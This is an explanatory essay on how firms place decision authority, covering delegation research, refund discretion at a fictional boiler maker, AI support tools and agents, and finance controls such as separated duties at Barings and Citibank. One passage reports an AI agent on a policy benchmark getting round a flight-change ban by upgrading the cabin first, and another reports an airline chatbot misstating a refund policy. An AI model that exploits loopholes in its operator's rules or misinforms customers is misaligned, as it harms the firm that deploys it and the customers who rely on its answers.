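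Customer service appears on the centralised side here, but this need not conflict with the boiler maker's generous refund rights. A store can have a customer service department, and the survey asked whether, for example, the head of menswear also had customer service as a task. A store could take customer service away from menswear and still let the staff at its service desk give refunds on their own. Dessein and colleagues did not test whether stores that followed the pattern sold more, so their results describe how the retailer divides authority but leave open whether it does so well.

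### Variation within finance and IT

Finance is not uniformly centralised either. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015), in *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, surveyed chief executives and chief financial officers in 2006 about five financial decisions. Respondents rated their own role from 1 (deciding alone) to 7 (leaving it entirely to others). About 950 chief executives and 525 chief financial officers of US companies answered, though not necessarily from the same companies. The shares who chose 1 or 2, meaning that they decided alone or nearly so, were:

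| Decision | Chief executives | Chief financial officers |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 46.5% | 9.5% |
| Mix of debt and equity | 39.5% | 23.9% |
| Payments to shareholders | 38.7% | 14.3% |
| Dividing capital between divisions | 38.1% | 19.2% |
| Investment | 36.3% | 13.8% |

The order fits the idea that decisions are made by the people who know most about them. A chief executive may know as much as anyone about buying another company, but needs the divisions' help to judge whether a factory should have a new machine. The differences are small, though, with an average rating of 2.9 for mergers and 3.0 for each of the other four decisions. Chief executives who kept one decision to themselves also tended to keep the others, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.69, so a lot of the variation is between people or companies rather than between types of decision.

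Chief executives with more than eight years in the job had odds of being in a higher category of delegation that were about a third lower. The odds were about 45% lower for mergers, the largest gap, but only about 20% lower for investment and allocating capital. This is plausible if long-serving chief executives learn more about possible acquisitions than about what goes on in each division. In companies with sales above $1 billion, the odds of more delegation were 72% to 118% higher, depending on which other factors Graham and colleagues controlled for. This fits Aghion and Tirole's theory that overloaded bosses delegate more.

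The executives described their own influence, and only 11% of the chief executives who received the survey replied. Graham and colleagues say that a survey at one point in time can't establish causes. Perhaps long service makes chief executives more knowledgeable and so less willing to delegate, or perhaps people who like control stay in the job longer.

The same kind of decision can also be made at different levels in different parts of a firm. McElheran (2014), in *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms*, studied who had the authority to buy IT at about 6,700 plants belonging to more than 3,000 US manufacturers. Most companies let some plants choose their own systems and decided for the rest. Plants that accounted for a larger share of the company's sales were more likely to choose for themselves, presumably because a badly suited system would do more damage there. Companies were significantly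 less likely to let plants choose when the plants had to coordinate production and therefore needed systems that could communicate, according to an account of the findings in Communications of the ACM.

McElheran gives Airbus as an example of what can go wrong. Two of its plants used incompatible versions of the same design software, which delayed the A380 airliner by two years and cost $6.1 billion in lost profits. Central purchasing can also fail, for example when a system suits a plant so badly that staff go back to manual workarounds.

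McElheran found less delegation in larger firms, whereas Graham and colleagues found more. Both results can be right because the studies measure different kinds of delegation. In Graham and colleagues' survey, a chief executive delegates by handing a decision to another senior executive, who may also work at headquarters. In McElheran's data, delegation means that the decision leaves headquarters. A large company could therefore move decisions from its chief executive to other senior executives without passing them on to its plants. McElheran suggests that agency cost may explain why larger firms give their plants less authority.

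*Delegation of Authority In Business Organizations* (Colombo and Delmastro, 2004), a survey of 438 Italian metalworking firms, also found that the nature of a decision helps explain whether a plant manager has authority over it. According to Graham and colleagues' summary of the results, headquarters more often left certain tasks to the plant, including urgent ones.

### Knowing the answer or asking someone

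None of this reveals much about how technology affects discretion. Jensen and Meckling noted that information technology can centralise or decentralise decisions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, try to predict which will happen. They treat a hierarchy as a way to reduce how much employees have to learn. An employee can learn to solve a problem or pass it up to someone who already can. Learning takes effort, and asking takes up the other person's time. The most efficient arrangement is for employees to learn to solve the common problems and ask about the rare ones.

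Suppose it costs the invented boiler maker €200 a year to keep a repair worker trained to fix one type of fault, and €10 each time the worker calls a specialist at head office. Training is worthwhile for any fault the worker meets more than 20 times a year. If a searchable repair manual cuts the cost of training to €50, the threshold falls to five, and the worker decides more cases alone. If training still costs €200 but video calls cut the cost of asking to €4, the threshold rises to 50, and the specialist decides more cases.

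Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with nurses and ambassadors. Nurses with good access to medical information can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors once had to decide on war and peace themselves because a message home took too long, but now they can ask their ministers.

To test the idea, Bloom and colleagues combined 2006 interviews with plant managers with data on the technology in use at about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They asked how much the plant manager could invest without approval, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They then rescaled the answers to each question to average zero and combined them into one score. The score shows which plants have more freedom overall, but not whether plant managers are freer to hire people than to launch products.

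The study's measure of information technology was enterprise resource planning, software that gives managers current data on orders, stocks, staff and finances in one system. Managers' autonomy was about 0.19 standard deviations higher in plants that had it. The measure of communication technology was internal data networks, which were associated with autonomy about 0.19 standard deviations lower. On the factory floor, software for computer-aided design and manufacturing was associated with more control by workers over their tasks and pace. Networks were associated with less control, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

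The study's most persuasive finding is that one technology went with more autonomy and the other with less. If modern or well-run companies bought more technology and trusted their managers more, both technologies should have gone with more autonomy. The same would be true if the technologies made it easier to coordinate plants.

Bloom and colleagues also looked for differences in technology that were unrelated to how a company prefers to organise itself. SAP, the leading seller of enterprise resource planning software, comes from Walldorf in Germany. Companies further from Walldorf were less likely to have such software, and their plant managers had less autonomy. If distance from Walldorf affects autonomy only through the software, the software must be causing the difference. For networks, they used differences between countries in the regulated price of data lines. These prices matter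 more in industries that rely heavily on networks.

These tests support a causal interpretation but don't measure the size of the effect precisely. In a sample that included multinationals, the distance method gave an estimate of 1.9 standard deviations, with a standard error of 1.1. This is about ten times the estimate from the simple comparison.

An AI system can make it easier for workers to solve problems themselves or to ask someone else. An assistant that explains an unfamiliar fault to a repair worker does the first, which should move decisions towards the worker. A system that sends the specialist a clear summary of every fault does the second, which should move decisions towards head office. An AI agent that settles the case itself is closer to what Bloom and colleagues call automation, where a machine takes over the most routine tasks, so the worker handles fewer tasks and the manager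 keeps the exceptions. These predictions come from a theory that they tested on databases and networks, and it may not fit AI agents as well.

### When local discretion paid off

To learn whether firms put decisions in the right place, researchers need to compare results under more and less discretion. They can rarely assign discretion at random, but an experiment with procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, is an exception.

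In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) found that in the industries hit hardest by the 2008–09 recession, firms that had given plant managers more power before the crisis did better than centralised ones. This is consistent with the argument some people made at the time that conditions were changing too fast for headquarters to follow. Others had argued that firms should centralise, because cutting costs creates conflicts that only headquarters can settle.

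The design is clearest in an earlier draft, *Turbulence and Decentralization in Bad Times* (2016). Aghion and colleagues used firms in ten countries that they had interviewed in 2006, and a separate set of about 8,700 US plants. They measured the severity of the crisis by the fall in exports in each industry and country, and by how durable an industry's products were, since people can put off buying a car more easily than food. A single firm has little influence over either. They measured the division of power before the crisis, so a firm's troubles in the crisis could not have caused it.

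But firms chose how much to decentralise, and the ones that trusted their plant managers may have been better run in other ways. Aghion and colleagues tried to address this by accounting for management practices and by using the level of trust around a firm's headquarters, which predicts decentralisation. The second method works only if local trust doesn't help firms through a recession in another way, such as by making it easier to get credit from suppliers.

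The draft also attributes the advantage to rapid product turnover. Decentralised firms did better where companies were dropping old lines and launching new ones during the crisis, but decentralisation gave no significant protection where demand fell without that turnover. The benefit therefore seems to come from local knowledge going out of date quickly, and a firm in a stable market shouldn't expect the same gain. In a 2017 working paper, Aghion and colleagues attributed about 15% of the differences between countries in economic growth after the crisis to how decentralised their firms were. That figure extrapolates a long way from individual firms to whole economies, so I would put less weight on it than on the comparison between firms.

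### When overruling a test did not

Evidence from hiring points the other way. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red according to how well similar people had done in the job. Hiring managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could still hire anyone they chose.

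Staff turnover was a serious problem for these firms. Among workers whose jobs had ended, half had left within 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for differences between sites and dates. The test increased the time people stayed by just over 25%. This is fairly good causal evidence that the test provided useful information, as long as sites did not adopt it just when turnover was about to improve for other reasons.

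Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when managers overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant, such as a yellow one, while a higher-rated one, such as a green, went without a job. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The gain from introducing the test was about 26% at a site with the average exception rate, but about 9% at a site one standard deviation above it.

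If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it missed, more exceptions should have meant better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were often biased or mistaken. Another possible explanation is that the green applicants had turned the job down. The data don't include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions managers may have been hiring their second choice. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

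They also compared applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month with the applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants chosen over them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants chosen over them, but that difference was too imprecise to rely on. Data on output per hour from six of the firms showed no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster work.

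None of the firms banned exceptions, so the study didn't measure what a ban would do. Some managers may have had good reasons for overruling the test, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that taking away discretion could demoralise people. They suggest firms might limit exceptions by the managers who make the most, give managers more feedback, or tie their pay more closely to how their hires turn out. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

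The recession and hiring studies are compatible if discretion helps only when the person deciding knows something useful that a central rule or test leaves out. A plant manager whose customers have just switched from one product to another probably has such knowledge, but a recruiter filling a routine data-entry job often knows nothing useful beyond what is captured by a test built on earlier workers' records. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own judgement to be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks, so even within hiring a firm might reasonably require its call centre recruiters to follow the test and let its engineers choose their own colleagues.

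## Why can a service representative settle a complaint without asking?

The boiler maker lets its representative decide whether to refund a customer €90 partly because the representative usually knows more than anyone else at the firm about the customer's reasons. Knowledge isn't the only reason, since a purchasing clerk often knows more about an invoice than the finance manager but still isn't allowed to approve it. Complaints also get worse faster than invoices, one mistake costs less, and the firm can more easily find repeated mistakes later.

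### The case for deciding on the spot

To show why a quick answer matters, Bowen and Lawler (1991), in *Facing the Customer*, describe a passenger who reaches the gate on a Friday morning, 15 minutes before departure, with a travel coupon valid only from Monday to Thursday. The plane has empty seats and may leave before the clerk can reach a supervisor. The boiler maker's customer has no such deadline, but a customer who hears that head office will reply within ten days now has the delay to complain about as well as the original problem. The firm also pays for a second conversation.

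A training executive at Ritz-Carlton made the same point in JLC's *Owning the complaint*, saying that a problem staff settle at first contact usually costs the hotel much less than one that reaches the general manager. Ritz-Carlton sells courses in its methods, so it isn't neutral. The comparison may also be unfair, because the problems that reach a general manager are probably worse to begin with.

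A wrong refund costs the boiler maker at most €150, the limit in its payment system. The firm may miss any one wrong refund, but it has a good chance of catching a representative who gives them regularly. Suppose 40 representatives each give 50 refunds a month, and the quality team checks 300 of these 2,000 refunds at random. If one representative gives a tenth of their refunds without good reason, the team will have checked about 30 of that person's refunds after four months, and the chance that it has seen no bad ones is only about 4% (0.9³⁰). By then the representative has wasted about €1,800, or 20 refunds of €90. A single false invoice for €18,000 would cost ten times as much, and a later random check might find it too late for the firm to recover the money.

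### Ritz-Carlton's $2,000

Ritz-Carlton is well known for letting junior staff spend money on complaints. NIST's *The Ritz-Carlton Hotel Company, L.L.C*, a US government profile of the company as the winner of a 1999 quality award, reports that any employee could spend up to $2,000 to correct a problem or handle a complaint immediately. According to Ritz-Carlton Leadership Center's *The Power of Empowerment* (2019), the allowance applies to each guest and each incident, and staff need the general manager's permission to exceed it. The company says staff rarely use the full amount and spend much less on average, though it doesn't give the average. If that is right, the allowance matters mainly because staff know they won't have to ask.

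The allowance is part of a larger system. According to Ritz-Carlton's *1999 Application Summary* (2000), an employee who notices a guest's problem should leave their normal duties, act at once and find out how the guest reacts. If the guest is still dissatisfied, the employee escalates the complaint. Otherwise they record the incident and go back to work. The records go into a database of guests' preferences and past difficulties, so staff can see what went wrong on an earlier visit.

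Each hotel also counts its defects every day and weights them by seriousness. An unresolved difficulty scores 50 points and an adjustment to a guest's invoice scores 3, so an employee who refuses a small adjustment and leaves the guest unhappy hurts the hotel's score far more than one who agrees to it. This gives staff a reason to use their discretion, which a spending limit alone doesn't.

Ritz-Carlton also spends a lot on preparing people to make decisions. NIST reports that managers and employees receive 250 to 310 hours of training in their first year, more than six full working weeks. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the company pays to reduce agency cost before it delegates. NIST also reports that 99% of guests were satisfied, but luxury hotels differ from other firms in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the allowance contributed.

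### Limits, reason codes, samples and escalation

The boiler maker uses a cheaper version of the same controls. The payment system adds up a household's refunds for the same incident, so nobody can get round the €150 limit by splitting a large refund. Above €150, the representative passes the case to a team leader with a note of the facts, so the customer doesn't have to repeat them.

For every refund, the representative must choose a reason code from a short list, such as "missed appointment", "billing error" or "goodwill". The codes let the quality team compare representatives without reading each case. If one person gives three times as many goodwill refunds as colleagues who take similar calls, the team can check more of that person's cases. Some codes can also be checked automatically, for example by comparing a missed appointment with the engineers' schedule. No record can confirm that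 a customer deserved goodwill, so the team samples goodwill refunds more heavily.

Comparing representatives' refunds can mislead if they handle different customers. Someone who takes calls during a cold spell will hear about more broken boilers and give more refunds. Reason codes can also become less useful, because representatives who learn that "goodwill" attracts attention may start to choose another code.

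### When standard procedures work better

Bowen and Lawler were writing when giving service workers more freedom was fashionable. When one of them asked 27 managers at a seminar whether it was important for their business, all 27 raised their hands. Bowen and Lawler were more doubtful. They compared this approach with the "production-line approach", in which management designs the service and employees follow set steps, as at McDonald's. The published version of their article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Empowerment of Service Workers*, tells managers to look at five conditions, which come down to this:

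| Condition | Favours discretion | Favours standard procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Business strategy | Customers will pay for service that suits their needs | Customers want speed and a low price |
| Tie to the customer | A lasting relationship | A brief transaction |
| Technology | Jobs leave room for judgement | Equipment fixes how people do the job |
| Business environment | Frequent surprises | Predictable requests |
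| People | Managers trust staff, and staff want responsibility | Managers supervise closely, and staff prefer set tasks |

Two firms in the same industry can therefore choose differently and both do well, as FedEx and UPS did. FedEx encouraged its employees to use their judgement about customers' individual needs. UPS promised low prices and reliability, and gave its staff detailed rules based on studies of how long each task should take. Bowen and Lawler support their conditions mostly with company examples like these, so the conditions are more useful to a manager as questions to ask than as tested predictions.

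They also distinguish delivering a service from recovery, which means putting things right after a failure. A firm can standardise the first and allow discretion in the second, as UPS appeared to do. This seems to suit the boiler maker, whose booking staff should follow one procedure for arranging visits but need discretion after a missed visit, because it affects each household differently. Recovery can sometimes follow a rule as well. McDonald's replaces a cold burger unconditionally, so employees don't need to check the complaint first.

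Firms can pay too much attention to recovery. Bowen and Lawler cite research in which customers cared most about reliability, meaning the job is done properly the first time. De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, pooled studies of whether a well-handled failure can leave customers happier than no failure. On average, a well-handled failure raised satisfaction but had no significant effect on whether customers intended to buy again or recommend the firm. The boiler maker shouldn't expect generous refunds to make up for engineers who don't arrive.

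### What discretion was worth in car lending

Few studies estimate the monetary value of front-line discretion. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, 2015) is an exception. It covers about 2.1 million loans that a US car lender approved from 2009 onwards. The lender offered a rate for each application, and a finance manager at the dealership then negotiated the final rate with the buyer. The dealer could add up to two percentage points and keep the difference, or go below the lender's rate to help sell the car.

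Phillips and colleagues estimated profits from loans without a manufacturer's subsidy, because dealers had little freedom over subsidised loans. Dealers changed the rate on 60% of the unsubsidised loans, raising it more than twice as often as they lowered it.

To judge whether the changes helped, Phillips and colleagues needed to know how buyers respond to price. If dealers charge more to people who will accept anyway, a simple comparison makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. They therefore predicted each rate from the details of the loan and the rates on similar loans in other regions, and treated the difference between the predicted and actual rates as the dealer's judgement. This correction nearly tripled the estimated price sensitivity of the safest borrowers, from an elasticity of −0.38 to −1.10, which suggests that dealers learned something about buyers in conversation.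 The correction made no such difference in data from an online lender that set all its rates centrally.

They then estimated the lender's average profit per approved application under different arrangements:

| Period | Who sets the rate | Average profit | Difference from actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | Dealers, as actually happened | $2,888 | |
| All years | The lender, at its existing rates | $2,632 | −9% |
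| All years | The prediction, without the dealer's judgement | $2,562 | −11% |
| Last 12 months | Dealers, as actually happened | $2,626 | |
| Last 12 months | A central model that maximises profit | $3,150 | +20% |
| Last 12 months | The central model, plus dealers' adjustments | $3,167 | +21% |

Discretion added a lot of value compared with the lender's ordinary price list, but almost none when added to a good central model. Smith School of Business' *What Car Loans Can Teach Us About AI* describes a similar result from Canada, where models estimated buyers' sensitivity to price better than salespeople did if the company had rich data on its customers.

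The dealers' goals also mattered. On average, dealers cut rates for the riskiest borrowers by about 6%, although the lender bore the loss if those borrowers failed to repay. The lender would have earned about 2% more from that group at its own rates.

The 20% gain is an estimate, since the lender never tried the model's prices. Part of it came from charging more. The model's rates averaged 7.7% in the last year, while the actual average was 6.8%, so a gain for the lender is not necessarily a gain for borrowers. Refunds also differ from loans because much of what matters, such as a customer's lost pay, may not be in the firm's data. A central model could suggest €60 for a missed appointment, and the representative could still raise it after hearing details the model lacked.

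### Unequal treatment and customers who keep asking

When representatives may settle the same complaint differently, some customers will get less than others. Bowen and Lawler warn that many customers value fairness and don't like to see someone else get a special deal. They add that an employee who breaks a rule may not know why it exists. The restriction on the Friday passenger's coupon might come from an international agreement on fares, and waiving it at the gate could then cause the airline serious trouble.

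Discretion can also hide discrimination. Phillips and colleagues mention several class-action lawsuits accusing car lenders of it. To address this concern, some US banks stopped letting dealers raise rates and instead paid them a fixed percentage of each loan. Jiang, Wei and colleagues, in *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto Loan Market*, found that these banks' rates then fell for borrowers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. But the banks lost market share among the low-score borrowers. Presumably dealers sent those borrowers to other lenders that still let dealers earn more. If so, dealers still had discretion over which lenders a buyer heard about.

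At the boiler maker, representatives could favour friends or people who sound like them. The firm can forbid them to handle the accounts of people they know, and compare refunds across districts for customers with the same reason code. The quality team needs to sample refusals as well as refunds, because a sample of refunds alone would miss customers whom representatives wrongly refused.

Discretion also rewards customers who keep calling. If each representative independently agrees to half of all borderline claims, a customer willing to ring three times has an 87.5% chance of a refund. Once customers learn this, the firm pays for more calls and more refunds, and patient or timid customers subsidise the others. Showing earlier refusals to the next representative would help, but that representative should still be able to change the answer if the customer brings new facts.

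### Spreading expert knowledge to every desk

A representative's knowledge comes partly from the customer and partly from experience, and an AI assistant can supply some of what experience teaches. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a tool that suggested replies to support workers at a large company selling business software. Most of the workers were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small US firms in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The tool's supplier built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats labelled by outcome, giving more weight to those of top performers. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

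The data cover 5,172 workers and 3 million chats. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in a worker's results with the results of colleagues who didn't yet have the tool. Managers chose who went first, which might have favoured better workers, but a check based on when each worker's team first got the tool gave effects at least as large. The number of problems solved per hour changed as follows:

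| Workers | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No change |

Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. Less skilled workers also began to write more like skilled ones. Both suggest that the tool passed on habits that experts find hard to explain, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, it made some local knowledge easier to pass on, to the front line instead of to head office.

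Some of this knowledge stayed with the workers. When the tool broke down, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had often ignored them did not. The estimates are noisy because breakdowns were rare.

Customers' requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. This fits Bloom and colleagues' prediction that workers make more decisions themselves when they can get answers more easily. But the workers had only become better at using the authority they already had; the company had not given anyone a larger refund limit or a new right to decide.

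The best workers gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. They still followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a good one. Their formal authority was unchanged, but the tool had more influence over what they told customers. The tool may also have fewer good examples to learn from if experts stop writing their own replies.

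Customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba were also more positive about speed than about quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment there, reports a survey in which 77% agreed that AI suggestions made them faster and about two-thirds agreed that the suggestions improved the service. These are opinions, and people often notice time saved more easily than their own mistakes.

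### Who answers for what a chatbot promises?

When an AI system replies to customers directly, nobody can correct a bad reply before the customer relies on it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved such a reply. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the law firm Lerners, the reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow this, but Moffatt did not read it. Employees later refused the refund.

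Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* recounts. The tribunal rejected this. It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt had claimed $880 and received $650.88 in damages.

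The chatbot had no right to grant a refund, but its promise still cost the airline money. A firm that blocks an AI agent from the payment system therefore also has to control what the agent tells customers. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it was based on the airline's failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

### Agents that settle cases themselves

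Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went beyond suggestions and had an AI assistant deal with matters such as refunds, returns and disputes. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and that customers now finished in under two minutes, down from 11. In May 2025, however, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

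Klarna's figures show that an AI system could quickly take over a large volume of work, but they don't include how many refunds were wrong. The chats an assistant can finish are also probably easier than the ones it passes on, which may partly explain a fall in average time.

Researchers can measure mistakes more directly by giving an agent a written policy and checking what it does. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) does this for online shopping and airline bookings. One AI model plays the customer, and the agent can look up orders, change bookings and issue refunds. A program then compares the company's records with what they would contain if the agent had followed the policy. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each shopping task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter of them. An agent this inconsistent would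 treat customers with identical claims differently, as a group of representatives might.

Models soon improved. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), Anthropic reported that its model completed about 89% of the shopping tasks and 98% of the telephone support tasks in a later version of the test. In one of the airline tasks, a customer wanted to change flights on a basic economy ticket, which the policy did not allow. The model found that the policy did allow the customer to upgrade to a better cabin and then change flights. The test counted this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

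A hotel might praise an employee for finding a solution like that. An airline might consider it good service, or a loophole that would cost a lot if every customer used it. Like Bowen and Lawler's clerk at the gate, the agent would need to know the reason for the rule to tell which it is. A high score on a test of written policy therefore doesn't show how much discretion an agent should have in cases that the policy's writers did not foresee.

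Payments companies have to set a similar limit for chargebacks, where a customer asks the bank to reverse a card payment. In PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026), Ben Griefer, the president of Maverick Payments, argues that agents should collect the evidence but a person should make the final decision when the disputed amount is large. This is one executive's opinion, but the reasoning is the same as for a representative's refund limit. The boiler maker could let an agent pay €50 for a missed appointment when the engineer's schedule confirms it, and have the agent pass goodwill claims to a representative along with a written record of the facts.

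## Why does finance keep proposing, approving and paying apart?

If the boiler maker's €18,000 payment for pumps goes to a thief, the money may be gone the same day. Finance offices therefore rely less on checking afterwards than customer service does. They divide the work of making each payment among several people, so that someone else has a chance to catch a theft or mistake before the money is sent.

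### One payment and seven people

The boiler maker's production planner orders 300 pumps at €60 each. Seven people handle the purchase from start to finish:

| Step | Who does it | Who must not do it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Add the supplier and its bank account to the system | Supplier records clerk | Anyone who approves or releases payments, because they could invent a supplier and pay it |
| Order the pumps | Production planner | The records clerk, who could add a relative's company and order from it |
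| Confirm that the pumps arrived | Warehouse worker | The planner, who could report a delivery that never came |
| Match the invoice and propose payment | Purchasing clerk | The planner or the warehouse worker, who could cover up their own mistakes |
| Approve the payment | Finance manager | The purchasing clerk, who could pass an inflated invoice |
| Release the money | Payments clerk | The finance manager, who could pay an invoice that nobody proposed |
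| Compare the bank statement with the firm's records | Accountant | The payments clerk, who could send money elsewhere and hide it |

Accountants call the purchasing clerk's comparison of the order, delivery note and invoice a three-way match. If 280 pumps arrive but the supplier bills for 300, the clerk will find an overcharge of €1,200. The comparison is useful because different people produced the three documents. If the planner had written the order and the invoice and signed for the delivery, the documents would match even if no pumps had arrived.

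Some frauds pass this test. Suppose a criminal poses as the pump supplier and emails the boiler maker, asking it to use a new bank account. The pumps are real and the invoice is correct, so the purchasing clerk and the finance manager have no reason to object. The accountant will see a payment of the right amount on the right day. Only the records clerk is well placed to stop the fraud, by ringing the supplier on the number already on file before changing the account.

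Separation also fails if two people steal together, but it still helps because a dishonest clerk has to find an accomplice and risk approaching someone who will report it. A firm with three office staff can't fill seven roles, so the owner might check the bank statements instead. That catches theft later than a separate approver would, but it's much better than leaving everything to one bookkeeper.

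### Limits, second approvals and internal audit

The finance manager may approve payments of up to €50,000 alone. Above that, the finance director must approve as well. As with refunds, splitting a payment doesn't avoid the limit, which applies to each supplier's total over 30 days.

A second approval may make the first approver less careful. The finance manager may glance at a large invoice and assume that the director will study it, while the director assumes that the manager already has. To avoid this, the firm can ask them to check different things. The manager checks the invoice against the order, and the director checks whether the firm should be spending this much with this supplier.

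Internal audit is an office inside the firm that tests whether these controls work. An internal auditor might take 25 payments from the past year and look for the order, the delivery note and the approval behind each one. Auditors shouldn't approve payments, because they would then be checking their own decisions. Internal audit usually reports to the board's audit committee, so that the finance director can't suppress its findings. But it can normally only recommend changes, and managers may ignore its recommendations.

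### Proving it to outsiders

The boiler maker could run its finance office like this by choice, but it would face further legal requirements if it listed its shares in the United States. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires management at every listed company to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

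The Act doesn't say who may approve an invoice. Management has to judge its controls against a recognised framework, and most US companies use one from COSO, a body that five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor. COSO's framework has five components:

- The control environment covers the firm's standards, its board's oversight and who is responsible for what.
- Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, including fraud.
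- Control activities are the actions that deal with those risks, such as separating duties and approving payments.
- Information and communication means getting reliable information to the people who need it.
- Monitoring means checking that the rest still works.

COSO divides these into 17 principles, and a company has to decide for itself how to meet them.

Under section 404, management can't call a company's controls effective if they leave a reasonable possibility that a large error in the accounts would go unnoticed. This applies even if no money was lost and every figure that year was right. Shareholders and lenders can't watch the payments clerk at work, so they need evidence that would reveal theft if it happened.

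A record that an outsider can check is useful even when the decision was correct. With the order, delivery note and approval on file, an auditor can confirm the pump payment without trusting the finance manager. If the controls over all payments are reliable, the auditor can also test fewer of them individually. The record also protects honest staff, because a payments clerk accused of theft can show who approved the payment.

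Customer service has less need to keep these steps apart. If a representative gives a deserved refund but picks the wrong reason code, the customer is still happy. If a finance manager approves a genuine €18,000 invoice by word of mouth, the supplier is happy too, but the auditor cannot tell that payment from a fraudulent one.

### Barings

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its Singapore subsidiary. Nick Leeson, the subsidiary's general manager and head trader, also ran its back office, which processed the paperwork for trades. A bank's back office should confirm what traders have bought and sold, and notice any differences from what they report.

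Barings had authorised Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have involved little risk. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Leeson instead made large unauthorised bets on Japanese share and bond prices and hid the losses in secret accounts. The losses passed £200 million by the end of 1994 and reached £827 million two months later. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, more than double Barings' capital of about £350 million.

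Nobody can approve every trade on a fast-moving exchange beforehand, so a bank has to rely on limits and on having someone other than the trader settle the trades. Leeson controlled the settlement as well as the trading. He therefore held the first three of Fama and Jensen's four steps in practice, and most of the fourth.

London did have one chance to approve or refuse, because Leeson needed its money to cover the losses, but it didn't use the information it needed to judge his requests. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor, told the UK Parliament that London sent the money without independently checking the requests or comparing them with any known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers generally believed that they were lending to clients, but didn't ask why they had apparently lent over £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. The bank's credit committee never formally considered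 the loans.

Internal audit also found the problem when it reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994, and it recommended that Leeson stop running the back office. Barings didn't act. The losses were still smaller than the bank's capital at the end of that year, so a separate back office that autumn might have exposed them while Barings could survive. A record that outsiders can check helps only if they check it properly, and the outside auditor in Singapore had described the subsidiary's controls as satisfactory.

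### Citibank and Revlon

Barings had too few people involved in a decision, but Citibank sent about $900 million by mistake in August 2020 even though three people had checked the payment.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It meant to send them $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the whole outstanding principal out of its own money, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022) recounts.

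According to Jesse Furman, the judge at the trial, Citibank's software could process the interest payment only as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, so staff had to direct the principal to an internal account. One contractor entered the instructions, a second checked them, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. They needed to fill in three fields on the screen to keep the principal inside the bank, but all three people believed that one was enough.

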